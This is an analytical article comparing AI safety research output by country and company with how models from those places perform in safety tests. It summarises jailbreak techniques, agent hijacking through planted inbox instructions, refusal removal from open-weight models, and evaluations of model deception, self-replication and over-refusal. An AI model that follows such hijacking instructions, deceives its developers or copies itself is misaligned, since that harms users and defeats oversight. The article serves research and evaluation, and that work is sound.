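# Where AI alignment research is done, and how safely models built elsewhere behave

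## What is being compared, and why location might matter

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of a wider field, AI safety research, which also covers questions such as whether a system copes with faulty input or treats some groups of people unfairly. The United States publishes the most AI safety research, followed by China. Companies and institutes in France, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates also train capable AI models, in some cases with little safety research going on nearby. The amount of safety research a country publishes is a poor guide to how safely models built there behave, although it would be natural to expect models to be less safe where there is less research.

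China is the clearest case. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counted 6,772 English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organisation, 12% of the world total. But models from DeepSeek, the country's best-known AI developer, did badly in US government tests. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by NIST, the US standards agency, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round its safety training, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the tests under a presidential plan that directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the outcome as a win in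 a national competition. That is a good reason to look for other testers' results, although slanted presentation alone does not produce an 86-point gap.

A country that produces less of the research can also produce the model that behaves more safely. ETO attributes 4% of the articles to India and 21% to the United States. For *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) sent AI models disguised harmful requests, written for ten countries in a local language. On the Indian set, in Hindi, a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI gave unsafe answers 34.7% of the time, compared with 48.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

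### Research, company practice and behaviour

Such mismatches look less odd once one keeps apart a country's research output, a company's safety practices and a model's behaviour.

Research output is what people at universities, institutes and companies publish. ETO deliberately defines safety research broadly, as work on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. An article on keeping an image classifier accurate on noisy pictures counts the same as one on stopping a chatbot from deceiving its user, though only the second is alignment research. ETO asks readers to treat its figures as estimates.

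A company's safety practices are what it actually does, including whom it hires, what it tests before release and how fast it fixes flaws. Outsiders can see some of this in safety frameworks, which are policies that state which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and add that most risk management of this kind remains voluntary.

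Behaviour is what the finished model does when someone asks it for help with a crime, a stranger tries to manipulate it, the honest answer is unwelcome, or it has a chance to act without permission. Only tests can establish that. A developer may never use a good method published by a university across town, and it can train a cautious model using other people's papers without publishing anything itself.

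### Safeguards and attacks

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers then give it safety training. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they rate highly. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they write attacks on their own model and train it to withstand them. After this training, the model should refuse, for example, to write a script for defrauding pensioners. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A high rate does not prove good judgement, because a model may also decline harmless requests that look harmful, such as a nurse's question about dangerous doses of a medicine. Researchers call this over-refusal.

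Safety training is a model-level safeguard because it changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add system-level safeguards, such as filtering requests, checking answers before the user sees them, and closing the accounts of people who keep asking for malware. Each of these safeguards sometimes fails, so developers increasingly combine them, a practice Bengio and colleagues call defence in depth.

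A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. One example in XL-SafetyBench disguises a Korean request for help with housing fraud as an email from a professor who has ethics approval to study such crimes. Other jailbreaks put the request into Morse code or split a harmful task into questions that each look innocent.

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as an email account or a web browser. It can be hijacked by malicious instructions in the material it reads, even when the user means no harm. For example, if a user asks an agent to go through the day's inbox and one message contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, the agent may obey it. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), current agents are vulnerable because they receive trusted instructions and untrusted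 data as one combined input. For both jailbreaks and hijackings, testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, so a lower figure is safer. In the DeepSeek evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models.

Some developers keep their weights private. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and the developer cannot recall those copies. Open release helps researchers and small companies that could never afford to train such a model, but it weakens every safeguard described above. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has studied more than 30 advanced systems since 2023, says that basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals, that whoever runs the model can switch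 off an accompanying filter, and that the developer cannot patch copies it does not host.

### How nearby research could reach a model

Location could matter most obviously through hiring. A developer close to universities with strong safety groups can hire their graduates, who already know how to build a test set or spot a model that flatters its raters. They also bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which training data made an earlier model refuse almost everything. There is probably a good deal of this unpublished knowledge. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, and that outsiders don't know how much the most advanced models depend on newer methods in which AI helps people judge complex answers.

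Location might also matter because local evaluators, such as a government institute or an outside laboratory, can attack a model before its release and tell the developer what worked. AISI does this with leading companies, and it describes two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked on the earlier system across requests for help with biological misuse, while the later system took more than seven hours and a newly invented attack. AISI links this kind of progress to extra layers of safeguards and to companies' own efforts to find and repair jailbreaks, so the two figures don't measure how much the outside testing contributed.

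Pressure can influence developers even when no knowledge is passed on. A developer has its reputation to consider when its engineers meet safety researchers at seminars and its competitors publish better test results. Regulators with technical experts nearby can ask harder questions, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary safety practices into legal requirements.

On the other hand, location may matter little, because very little of this work has to stay in one country. Papers, datasets and testing tools are mostly public. Researchers at ETH Zurich created AgentDojo, the standard set of simulated tasks for measuring agent hijacking. CAISI in the United States fixed its faults, added new attacks and released the expanded version publicly. Testers from the British institute helped CAISI design those attacks, which targeted a model from Anthropic, an American company. Choi and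 colleagues work at Microsoft, BMW, South Korea's AI safety institute and universities in Munich, Ankara and Seoul, among other places. Researchers also change countries and take their unwritten knowledge with them.

The disagreement is about how much of the work a competent team can copy from public sources. If a paper and a dataset are enough, location should hardly matter, and differences between developers should reflect how much time and money they are willing to spend. If the difficult part is know-how that nobody writes down, a developer far from the research should do worse than an equally willing developer close to it. Such pairs are hard to find because developers differ in many other ways.

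### Other explanations for a gap

The first of these differences is a developer's own spending and priorities. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems while others took specialists many hours to break, and it attributes this mostly to the effort and resources that companies had put into their defences. AISI names no companies and gives no spending figures, so this explanation is the testers' informed judgement, not a measurement. Still, it suggests that country alone doesn't explain how safe a model is, since a wealthy developer with no research community around it can choose to fund safety work and one surrounded by experts can choose to release a model early.

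Whether a model is released openly or kept closed affects the test as well as the model. A tester who runs downloaded weights faces only the safeguards trained into the model, while one who reaches a closed model through the company's servers may also face filters. Two models with equally good safety training can therefore get quite different scores.

Differences in capability can make safety comparisons misleading. A weak model can look safe because it fails to give a usable answer to anything. Choi and colleagues recorded unsafe answers from CroissantLLM, a small French model, on only 8.0% of attempts, but 62.9% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent. A strong model, by contrast, may answer a request in a language or code that a weaker filter cannot interpret. Overall, capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack in AISI's data (R² = 0.097).

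National law and custom influence both what developers train their models to refuse and what testers think the models should refuse. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models for use in Chinese education, and its ranking reverses the American one. The US models declined between 39.5% and 50.4% of the requests that the benchmark says should be refused, while three of the four general-purpose Chinese models declined between 94.7% and 99.0%. Much of this gap reflects the benchmark's standard, since the Chinese lead was 28.9 points larger on content that is sensitive under Chinese norms than on content that is harmful anywhere. A refusal that satisfies a Chinese regulator may count as a fault elsewhere. Chinese models still led on the universally harmful requests, however. ELBench tests jailbreaks separately, so its refusal figures and NIST's 94% measure different things, and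 a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

Safety results also depend on how a test is run. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one AI model grade the same answers under 12 differently worded sets of instructions, and the share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found that switching otherwise identical questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. The choice of attack can matter far more. When CAISI tried to hijack agents running on one of Anthropic's models, the best standard attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best attack designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate over a set of five malicious tasks, from 57% with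 one attempt to 80% with 25.

Test results can still show consistent differences between models. In Zhang's experiment, the models in the middle of the ranking changed places as the wording changed. But under all 12 versions, DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate of harmful answers and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or joint lowest, though both come from Chinese companies.

### A gap that comes from openness alone

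Open release can create a difference between countries even when each developer's safety work is as good as its counterpart's in the other country. Suppose, using invented figures, that two countries have ten models each and that one laboratory runs the same jailbreaks on all twenty.

| | Closed models | Attack success rate, closed | Open-weight models | Attack success rate, open-weight | Average of all ten |
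|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 8 | 10% | 2 | 60% | 20% |
| Country B | 2 | 10% | 8 | 60% | 50% |

Country A's average is (8 × 10 + 2 × 60) ÷ 10, or 20%, and country B's is (2 × 10 + 8 × 60) ÷ 10, or 50%. A headline could truthfully report that attacks on models from country B succeed two and a half times as often, even though closed models from the two countries are equally safe, and so are open-weight models. The 30-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of closed and open-weight models in each country. Comparing closed models with closed models and open-weight models with open-weight models avoids this problem, but it works only if each country has some of both.

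Choi and colleagues found an effect of this kind while studying a different question. Across ten leading models, those that resisted jailbreaks better also noticed local taboos more often, with a correlation of −0.74 between attack success and cultural awareness. Most of that correlation came from three open-weight models. Among the seven closed models it was −0.27, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Openness does not seem to be a complete explanation, though, because attack success rates for the three open-weight models were 18.1% for Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, 92.0% for the American Llama 4 Maverick, and 98.8% for the French Mistral Large 3.

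Comparing only models of the same type can hide part of the effect of local research. Suppose companies in country A keep their weights private because local researchers persuaded them that open release is dangerous. Keeping weights private would then be one of the ways research makes models safer, but a comparison within each type would leave it out. That comparison is still the better one for finding out whether nearby research improves safety training. The raw averages of 20% and 50% are more relevant to what criminals can do with the models a country releases.

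## Counting safety research by country and by company

Testing whether nearby research makes models safer requires knowing where the research happens. Most attempts to find out count published articles, because articles are public and list their authors' employers. The widest count comes from ETO at Georgetown, whose latest edition covers 2019 to 2024. Other counts cover conference papers, the output of individual companies, or researchers, and their rankings differ considerably from ETO's.

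### How ETO decides what counts

ETO's *Documentation* describes a collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles, including preprints. Classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled examples, use titles and abstracts to sort the articles. One picks out the articles about AI, and another picks out the AI articles that concern safety.

To build the safety classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant to AI safety or not. They then developed 83 rules, mostly keyword or date matches, that produced rough labels for these articles and 15,000 more, and trained the classifier on the rough labels.

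When ETO compared the classifier's results with human judgements, 73.1% of the articles marked as safety research deserved the label, and the classifier had found 79.8% of those that did. The articles it missed partly offset the ones it marked wrongly. Of every 1,000 articles it marks, 731 are right, and if those are 79.8% of the true total, there are about 916 safety articles. On these figures, the count is about 9% too high. The real error may be larger, because ETO's scores imply that roughly 30% of the articles in this check were safety research, compared with about 3% of AI articles overall. A larger share of the full collection is therefore irrelevant and could be marked by mistake. Human readers also disagree about which articles count as safety research. When other researchers independently marked 256 of the articles, they gave the same answer as the first reader 75% of the time.

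Part of that disagreement comes from how much the definition covers. ETO includes work on explaining a model's decisions, removing unwanted bias, monitoring systems in use and training the people who operate them. It leaves out general improvements in accuracy and most research on privacy. Public policy research is less likely to qualify, even when it discusses AI safety.

An article's country depends on where its authors worked when they wrote it. In an example from ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, a professor moves from the University of Texas to the University of Tokyo. The articles she wrote in Texas still count as American, and her later ones count as Japanese, wherever she was born. An article with authors in two countries counts once for each, so national shares overlap.

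Some researchers divide the credit instead. If an article has one author in Beijing and three in Pittsburgh, China gets a quarter of the credit and the United States three quarters. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) used this method for all AI research and put China's share at nearly 36% in 2025. ETO's figure, which gives every country full credit, is 25% for 2019 to 2024. The years and databases differ too, so the counting method explains only some of that gap.

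China's total is probably too low, because the safety classifier handles only articles with an English title or abstract, and ETO has lost access to sources that covered many journals published in China. ETO also warns that the most recent two years of data may be substantially incomplete for every country, and it can't assign a country to 28% of the organisations in its records.

### The ranking by country

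The table below combines ETO's counts of safety articles and of all AI articles for the same six years. The last column is safety articles as a share of all AI articles. "Highly cited" means among the most cited 10% of safety articles from the same year.

| Country | Safety articles | World share | Growth, 2019–2024 | Highly cited safety articles | All AI articles | Safety as share of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
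| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 261,681 | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 459,932 | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 66,723 | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 77,219 | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 | 186,797 | 1.2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 209 | 44,181 | 3.4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 230 | outside top ten | at least 2.9% |
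| France | 1,159 | 2% | 109% | 99 or fewer | 40,424 | 2.9% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 176% | 100 | 42,216 | 2.5% |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | 99 or fewer | 57,389 | 1.6% |

The United States has published nearly twice as many safety articles as China, but the share that are highly cited is almost the same (13.9% against 13.5%). India's share is 4.3%. Singapore publishes too few safety articles to reach the top ten by volume, but 165 of them, more than one in six, are highly cited. These figures give little support to the idea that Chinese safety research is large in volume but ignored by everyone else, although citations measure attention, and a much-criticised paper can be cited as often as a useful one.

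Carnegie Mellon University published the most safety articles (646), ahead of Tsinghua University in Beijing (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). Tsinghua published the most highly cited articles (145), followed by Carnegie Mellon (126) and Google (119). The Technical University of Munich, with 340 articles, is the only European institution among the ten most productive.

None of the Gulf states appears in the country ranking, so the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar each have at most 931 safety articles, the total for tenth-placed Japan. No Gulf university or company is among the top ten institutions, where the lowest total is 326. Saudi Arabia's absence is the most surprising, because it ranks tenth in the world for highly cited AI research of all kinds, with 5,198 articles. It has at most 99 highly cited safety articles. These safety figures are upper limits, and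 the true Gulf numbers could be much lower.

### Safety as a share of each country's AI research

Large countries publish a lot on most subjects, so it helps to compare the share of each country's AI research that concerns safety. That share is 4.5% for the United States (11,829 ÷ 261,681) and 1.5% for China (6,772 ÷ 459,932), so the American share is about three times as large. Semafor reported a wider gap, 5% against 1%, from ETO's older data for 2017 to 2021, but those figures are rounded to whole numbers, which makes the comparison rough.

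The contrast with safety research is sharpest for language models, the systems this debate is mostly about. ETO counts 37,377 Chinese articles on language models and 19,925 American ones. China therefore publishes nearly twice as much as the United States on the subject, although it publishes little more than half as much on safety.

China's share is low compared with the American one, but so are Japan's (1.6%), India's (1.2%) and South Korea's, which must be below 2%. Shares also vary widely within China. At Tsinghua, 588 of 14,290 AI articles (4.1%) concern safety, which is close to the American average. At the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the share is 1.9%.

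The total matters more if safety research reaches developers through hiring, and by that standard China is the second-best place in the world to build a safe model. The share is probably a better guide to pressure from colleagues, since it indicates how often an AI researcher meets someone who works on safety, and China's share is lower than France's or Italy's.

### Has the American share really fallen?

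The American share has fallen with each new edition of ETO's count. *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, put it at 40%. *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, put it at 30%, and the current edition, the third, puts it at 21%. China's share was 12% in all three. The American share of highly cited articles fell just as steeply, from 58% to 44% to 30%.

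The underlying numbers don't fit a collapse in American output. Each edition drops one year and adds another, so most of the articles should be the same. The second edition had about 45,000 articles, 30% of them American, or about 13,500. The third has 11,829 American articles, about 1,700 fewer. Because it replaced 2018 with 2024 and American output was growing, the American total should have risen. It could fall only if older articles left the data or lost their American label.

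According to *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, ETO rebuilt its system for matching authors to employers and countries, which lowered some publication counts. It also removed the Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7% of its publications as a result. ETO found that loss fairly even across regions, so the corrected affiliations are the likelier cause of a drop in one country's share. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019–2024 figures build on these changes.

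The earlier drop, from 40% to 30%, is also too large to be explained by the change in years alone. The first edition had about 30,000 articles, roughly 12,000 American and 18,000 others. The second had 13,500 American and 31,500 others. If only the years had changed, the single new year would have had to add at least 13,500 articles without an American author, three quarters as many as the previous six years combined. ETO reported an especially big jump in 2023, but not one that large.

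The American lead over China in safety research has shrunk, though it is hard to establish by how much. American output grew 66% between 2019 and 2024, while Chinese output grew 365%. If both grew at a steady rate, the United States published about 1,500 safety articles in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024, while China went from about 460 to 2,100. The American lead would then have fallen from more than three to one to less than 1.2 to one, a change the six-year totals don't show. The steady rate is an assumption, and recent Chinese articles may be missing, but research totals from 2019 onwards are already out of date for comparison with models released in 2026.

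### Papers at the main machine-learning conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) is a newer count that uses a narrower definition and a more clearly defined set of papers. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences, by their titles and abstracts. The model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the Chinese developer whose safety record is in dispute. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in a category for the safety of advanced AI and misalignment. Papers on fairness, factual accuracy and general reliability went into other categories, although ETO would count many of them as safety research.

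Safety papers made up 0.3% of the total in 2019 (9 of 2,701) and 1.5% in 2023. Their share rose to 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979), not counting that year's NeurIPS. Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, is the largest topic, with 657 papers. Alignment training has 457, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't easily check, has 164. Only nine papers concern control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developer.

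The counts by organisation depend heavily on how papers are credited. If each paper is credited only to its lead organisation, the top three are MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, with 48 papers; the Montreal institute Mila, with 46; and Google DeepMind, with 42. If a paper is credited to every organisation with an affiliated author, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The rules for assigning a lead organisation were looser for non-commercial bodies, which raised Mila's count in particular.

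These organisations account for a small and slightly shrinking part of the field. The project searched the text of each safety paper for a fixed list of safety organisations and funders. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available mentioned at least one. The other 804 came from researchers with no detected link to any of them. The project has not published a breakdown of where those researchers work, which a map by country would need.

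Safety research can be counted by country and by company, because the list of safety papers is public and other people have collected authors' affiliations. *ICLR 2026 Affiliation Dataset*, posted by the user stared, covers 5,356 conference papers. It takes each affiliation from the paper itself, which avoids the common error of relying on conference profiles that can attach an author's current job to all their past papers. Someone would still need to match the two lists, and the result would cover only one conference in one year.

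There is reason to expect a large Chinese contribution. Ling's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* reports an analysis of ICLR 2026 papers on all subjects. Mainland China accounted for about 44% of the output of the top 50 institutions and the United States for about 32%. Tsinghua alone had 332 papers. If Chinese authors wrote safety papers at anything like the average rate for the conference, they would account for a major part of those 804. ETO's figures suggest that their rate is lower, so it would be unwise to guess whether their share is large or small.

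A third count shows how unstable such rankings can be. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks "responsible AI" papers at selected conferences. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.*, a news summary of the index, gives China 812 such papers in 2025 and the United States 394. In 2024 the United States had led by 788 to 322. It seems unlikely that American research on the subject really fell by half in a year, and a change in the data or the selection of papers may partly explain the drop. The category is also very broad. Stanford HAI's framework includes privacy, the handling of training data and environmental sustainability, so a paper on the electricity used in a training run could raise a country's count without examining how any model behaves.

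### Companies

ETO also ranks companies by safety articles. Dividing by ETO's totals for AI research gives the same kind of share as for countries.

| Company | Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | All AI articles | Safety as share of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | United States | 363 | 4,575 | 7.9% |
| Microsoft | United States | 326 | 4,641 | 7.0% |
| IBM | United States | 241 | 2,673 | 9.0% |
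| Amazon | United States | 194 | 2,456 | 7.9% |
| Tencent | China | 162 | 3,410 | 4.8% |
| Alibaba | China | 125 | 3,663 | 3.4% |
| Meta | United States | 124 | 1,746 | 7.1% |
| Robert Bosch | Germany | 93 | outside top ten | at least 5.8% |
| Nvidia | United States | 83 | 1,614 | 5.1% |
| Baidu | China | 76 | 1,809 | 4.2% |

Together, the six American companies devote 7.5% of their AI articles to safety, and the three Chinese companies devote 4.1%. The ratio is less than two to one, compared with three to one between the countries. Large Chinese technology companies devote a larger share of their publications to safety than Chinese researchers in general do.

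The table includes Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. ETO's broad definition of safety research, which covers making a car's vision system reliable in bad weather, helps explain Bosch's position. ETO lists the company among the most prolific corporate publishers on autonomy, a field that includes self-driving cars.

The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic has more to do with where they publish. Both put a lot of research on their own websites, and Anthropic keeps some of it on a separate alignment blog that a search of its main research page would miss. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open database and one of ETO's sources. They had to collect both companies' work from the companies' sites.

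After filling those gaps, Strauss and colleagues counted 383 safety and reliability papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI between January 2020 and March 2025, and 795 from six leading American universities. They then divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so OpenAI gets credit for half a paper if two of the four authors work there. The order changes when institutions are ranked by citations instead of number of papers, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each having far more citations for this work than any of the six universities.

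Missing data is only part of the explanation, because the leading developers publish few papers. Tenth place in ETO's ranking takes 76 articles. The conference count, which covered a longer period but used a narrower definition, found 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for work on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They included papers that appeared on the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, or whose first author worked there. From January 2022 to July 2024, they found 80 papers for the three companies combined. Of these, 31 were on better ways to use human feedback in training, one was on building deliberately misaligned models for study, and none were on controlling a model that might be misaligned.

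Companies also leave some of their safety research unpublished. Delaney and colleagues point out that a method for making a model safer may also make it more useful, so publishing it could help competitors. Details of a defence can help attackers, and sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper. A short list of publications could therefore mean either that a developer does little safety work or that it keeps much of it private.

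Google DeepMind is hard to assign to one country because it has its headquarters in London and an American owner. ETO assigns organisations to countries mainly through a public registry and does not group subsidiaries with their parents. A paper could therefore count as British if its authors write "DeepMind" and as American if they write "Google". Either label can be justified, since London matters for hiring and informal contact, while the parent company in California has the final say over budgets and releases. Moving DeepMind's 107 conference papers from one country to the other would change the British position far more than the American one.

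There is almost no data on most other developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Mistral and the Gulf companies are all outside ETO's top ten, so each has at most 76 recorded articles, and they may be missing for the same reasons as OpenAI. Strauss et al. and Delaney et al. studied only companies with American owners. Alibaba is an exception, with 125 articles, but a company of that size also does research on shopping and logistics, and ETO's total does not separate out work on its Qwen models.

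### Counting people instead of papers

Headcounts avoid some of these difficulties because they include researchers who never publish. An informal 2025 estimate put about 600 people in full-time technical AI safety work worldwide and another 500 in related policy, governance and advocacy. A 2022 estimate had put the technical figure at about 300. The 2025 technical figure comes from a list of 67 active organisations. The compiler looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess.

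The guesses are rough. The list included one organisation twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It gave Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers, but someone familiar with the team thought it had more than 40. It left out people who work on safety only part of the time, which probably excludes many engineers at large developers. Revisions have also tended to raise the estimates. The 2022 version put the number of technical researchers in 2016 at fewer than 50, while the 2025 version puts it at more than 100. Part of that increase is an artefact of the newer method, which counts each organisation's present staff in every year since its founding.

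The larger problem for comparing countries is how organisations get onto the list. The compiler started from organisations already known in the AI safety field, with help from a contact at MATS, and most of that community works in English. A five-person charity in Berkeley or London with a good website is therefore much easier to find than a professor in Beijing or Abu Dhabi whose students spend half their time on jailbreaks, especially if the group's page is in Chinese or never uses the phrase "AI safety". This could leave out many people, since about five in six of the 2026 safety papers in the conference count had no detected link to a known safety organisation or funder. A ranking of countries by headcount would depend largely on which groups the compiler already knew.

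## Safety research in China and its distance from the model developers

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and promotes AI safety, finds Chinese research groups through the papers they write, so its count can include groups without an English website. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia's July 2026 report on the state of AI safety in China identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Concordia counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025.

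Concordia's definition of safety research has been much narrower than ETO's. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covers only papers on large general-purpose models and on AI models for scientific research, which leaves out a good deal of safety work on smaller systems. A group counted as "key" if one of its members was among the last two or three authors, usually the supervisors, on at least three such papers. By those rules, China had 11 key groups in May 2024 and had produced nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months. If the rules haven't changed, monthly output has almost quadrupled in two years, though this is a rough comparison between one month in 2026 and a six-month average.

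### Who does the work

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, co-authored about one in ten of the papers in the 2026 report. The 2024 list included two groups each from Tsinghua University, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It also included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and ByteDance's Responsible AI team. Concordia left ByteDance off its map of Chinese research cities because the people who had done the relevant work were in the United States.

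Alignment was the most common topic of Chinese safety papers in 2024. Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University, for example, worked on using a weaker model to correct a stronger one. Researchers from Tsinghua and the company RealAI developed attacks that used altered images to fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Shanghai AI Lab built SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that covers biological harm and malware, and FLAMES, which tests for Chinese values such as harmony as well as for general harmlessness. Few papers tried to explain what happens inside large models, although interpretability is the largest safety topic at the main machine-learning conferences. Concordia AI attributes this partly to Chinese interpretability researchers mostly studying models too small to be included in its count of safety papers. More recent topics include safer protein-design models and measurements of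 whether AI agents can copy themselves, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national network of research institutes, also publishes a lot of safety research by ETO's broader definition. Beijing has a dedicated AI safety institute, which in spring 2026 released a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had spread quickly in China (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*).

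Little safety research in China happens outside these established institutions. The writer Nick Corvino, quoted in EconoTimes, says independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Chinese philanthropy supports few of them, and a foreign charity must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner. A Chinese researcher who wants to work on safety full time has far fewer places to go than an American or British researcher, who can leave a university for a small non-profit group.

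In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the AI summit in Paris. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. That summer the association hosted the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. But there is little sign that it tests companies' models before release, as Britain's institute does. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) concludes that the association brings together leading experts but faces obstacles to turning its ambition into influence.

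### Shanghai AI Lab's framework and tests

Shanghai AI Lab has the most developed testing programme. In 2025, the lab and Concordia published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets two kinds of threshold for dangerous abilities. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. A developer can release a model that is below the yellow line, in the green zone, and continue to monitor it. If the model is between the two lines, the developer should add safeguards and control who gets access. If it is past the red line, the developer should stop developing or offering it.

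In its first technical report, from July 2025, the laboratory applied these lines to about 20 Chinese and Western models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, deception of developers, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between agents. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models were in it for deception or self-replication. None reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. Jack Clark of Anthropic noted in his newsletter, Import AI, that the results resembled those of Western laboratories.

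*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated five of the seven areas. It reports tests of 13 models, eight from Chinese companies and five from American ones. The Chinese models included at least one each from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai (which the report calls Zhipu). None came from DeepSeek, although the report mentions DeepSeek when it describes the selection of models.

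For the cyberattack tests, the researchers gave ten models hacking tools and up to five attempts at each of 32 simulated targets. In the simplest tasks, the target was one computer with a known flaw. In others, vulnerable computers were hidden among secure ones, the model had to break into one computer to reach the next, or the target was behind a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious traffic. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more capable attackers, and gives slightly more weight to the second and third kinds of task.

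| Model | Country | One vulnerable computer | Mixed network | Chained break-in | Behind a firewall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 59% | 37% | 13% | 33% | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 41% | 37% | 7% | 33% | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | China | 35% | 26% | 13% | 0% | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | China | 35% | 26% | 7% | 0% | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 41% | 21% | 7% | 0% | 0.166 |
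| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 47% | 16% | 7% | 0% | 0.161 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | China | 35% | 5% | 0% | 33% | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | China | 29% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 | China | 24% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.063 |
| Grok 4 | United States | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.012 |

The report's text says that no model got past a firewall, but its scores list one success in three for three models. The overall scores include those successes. Without them, MiniMax M2.1 would fall from 0.153 to 0.086, though the ranking of the ten models would not change. The text also names Seed-OSS as the weakest model, although two others scored lower. No model finished the hardest chained attack. All of these models were available by January 2026, so their failures are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

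The two most dangerous models on this test are American, because they are the most capable. The test measured what a model can do when someone sets it up as an attacker, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic and OpenAI trained their models less carefully. The American tests of DeepSeek measured how often a model agrees to malicious requests, and a model that is weak at hacking can still try to help anyone who asks.

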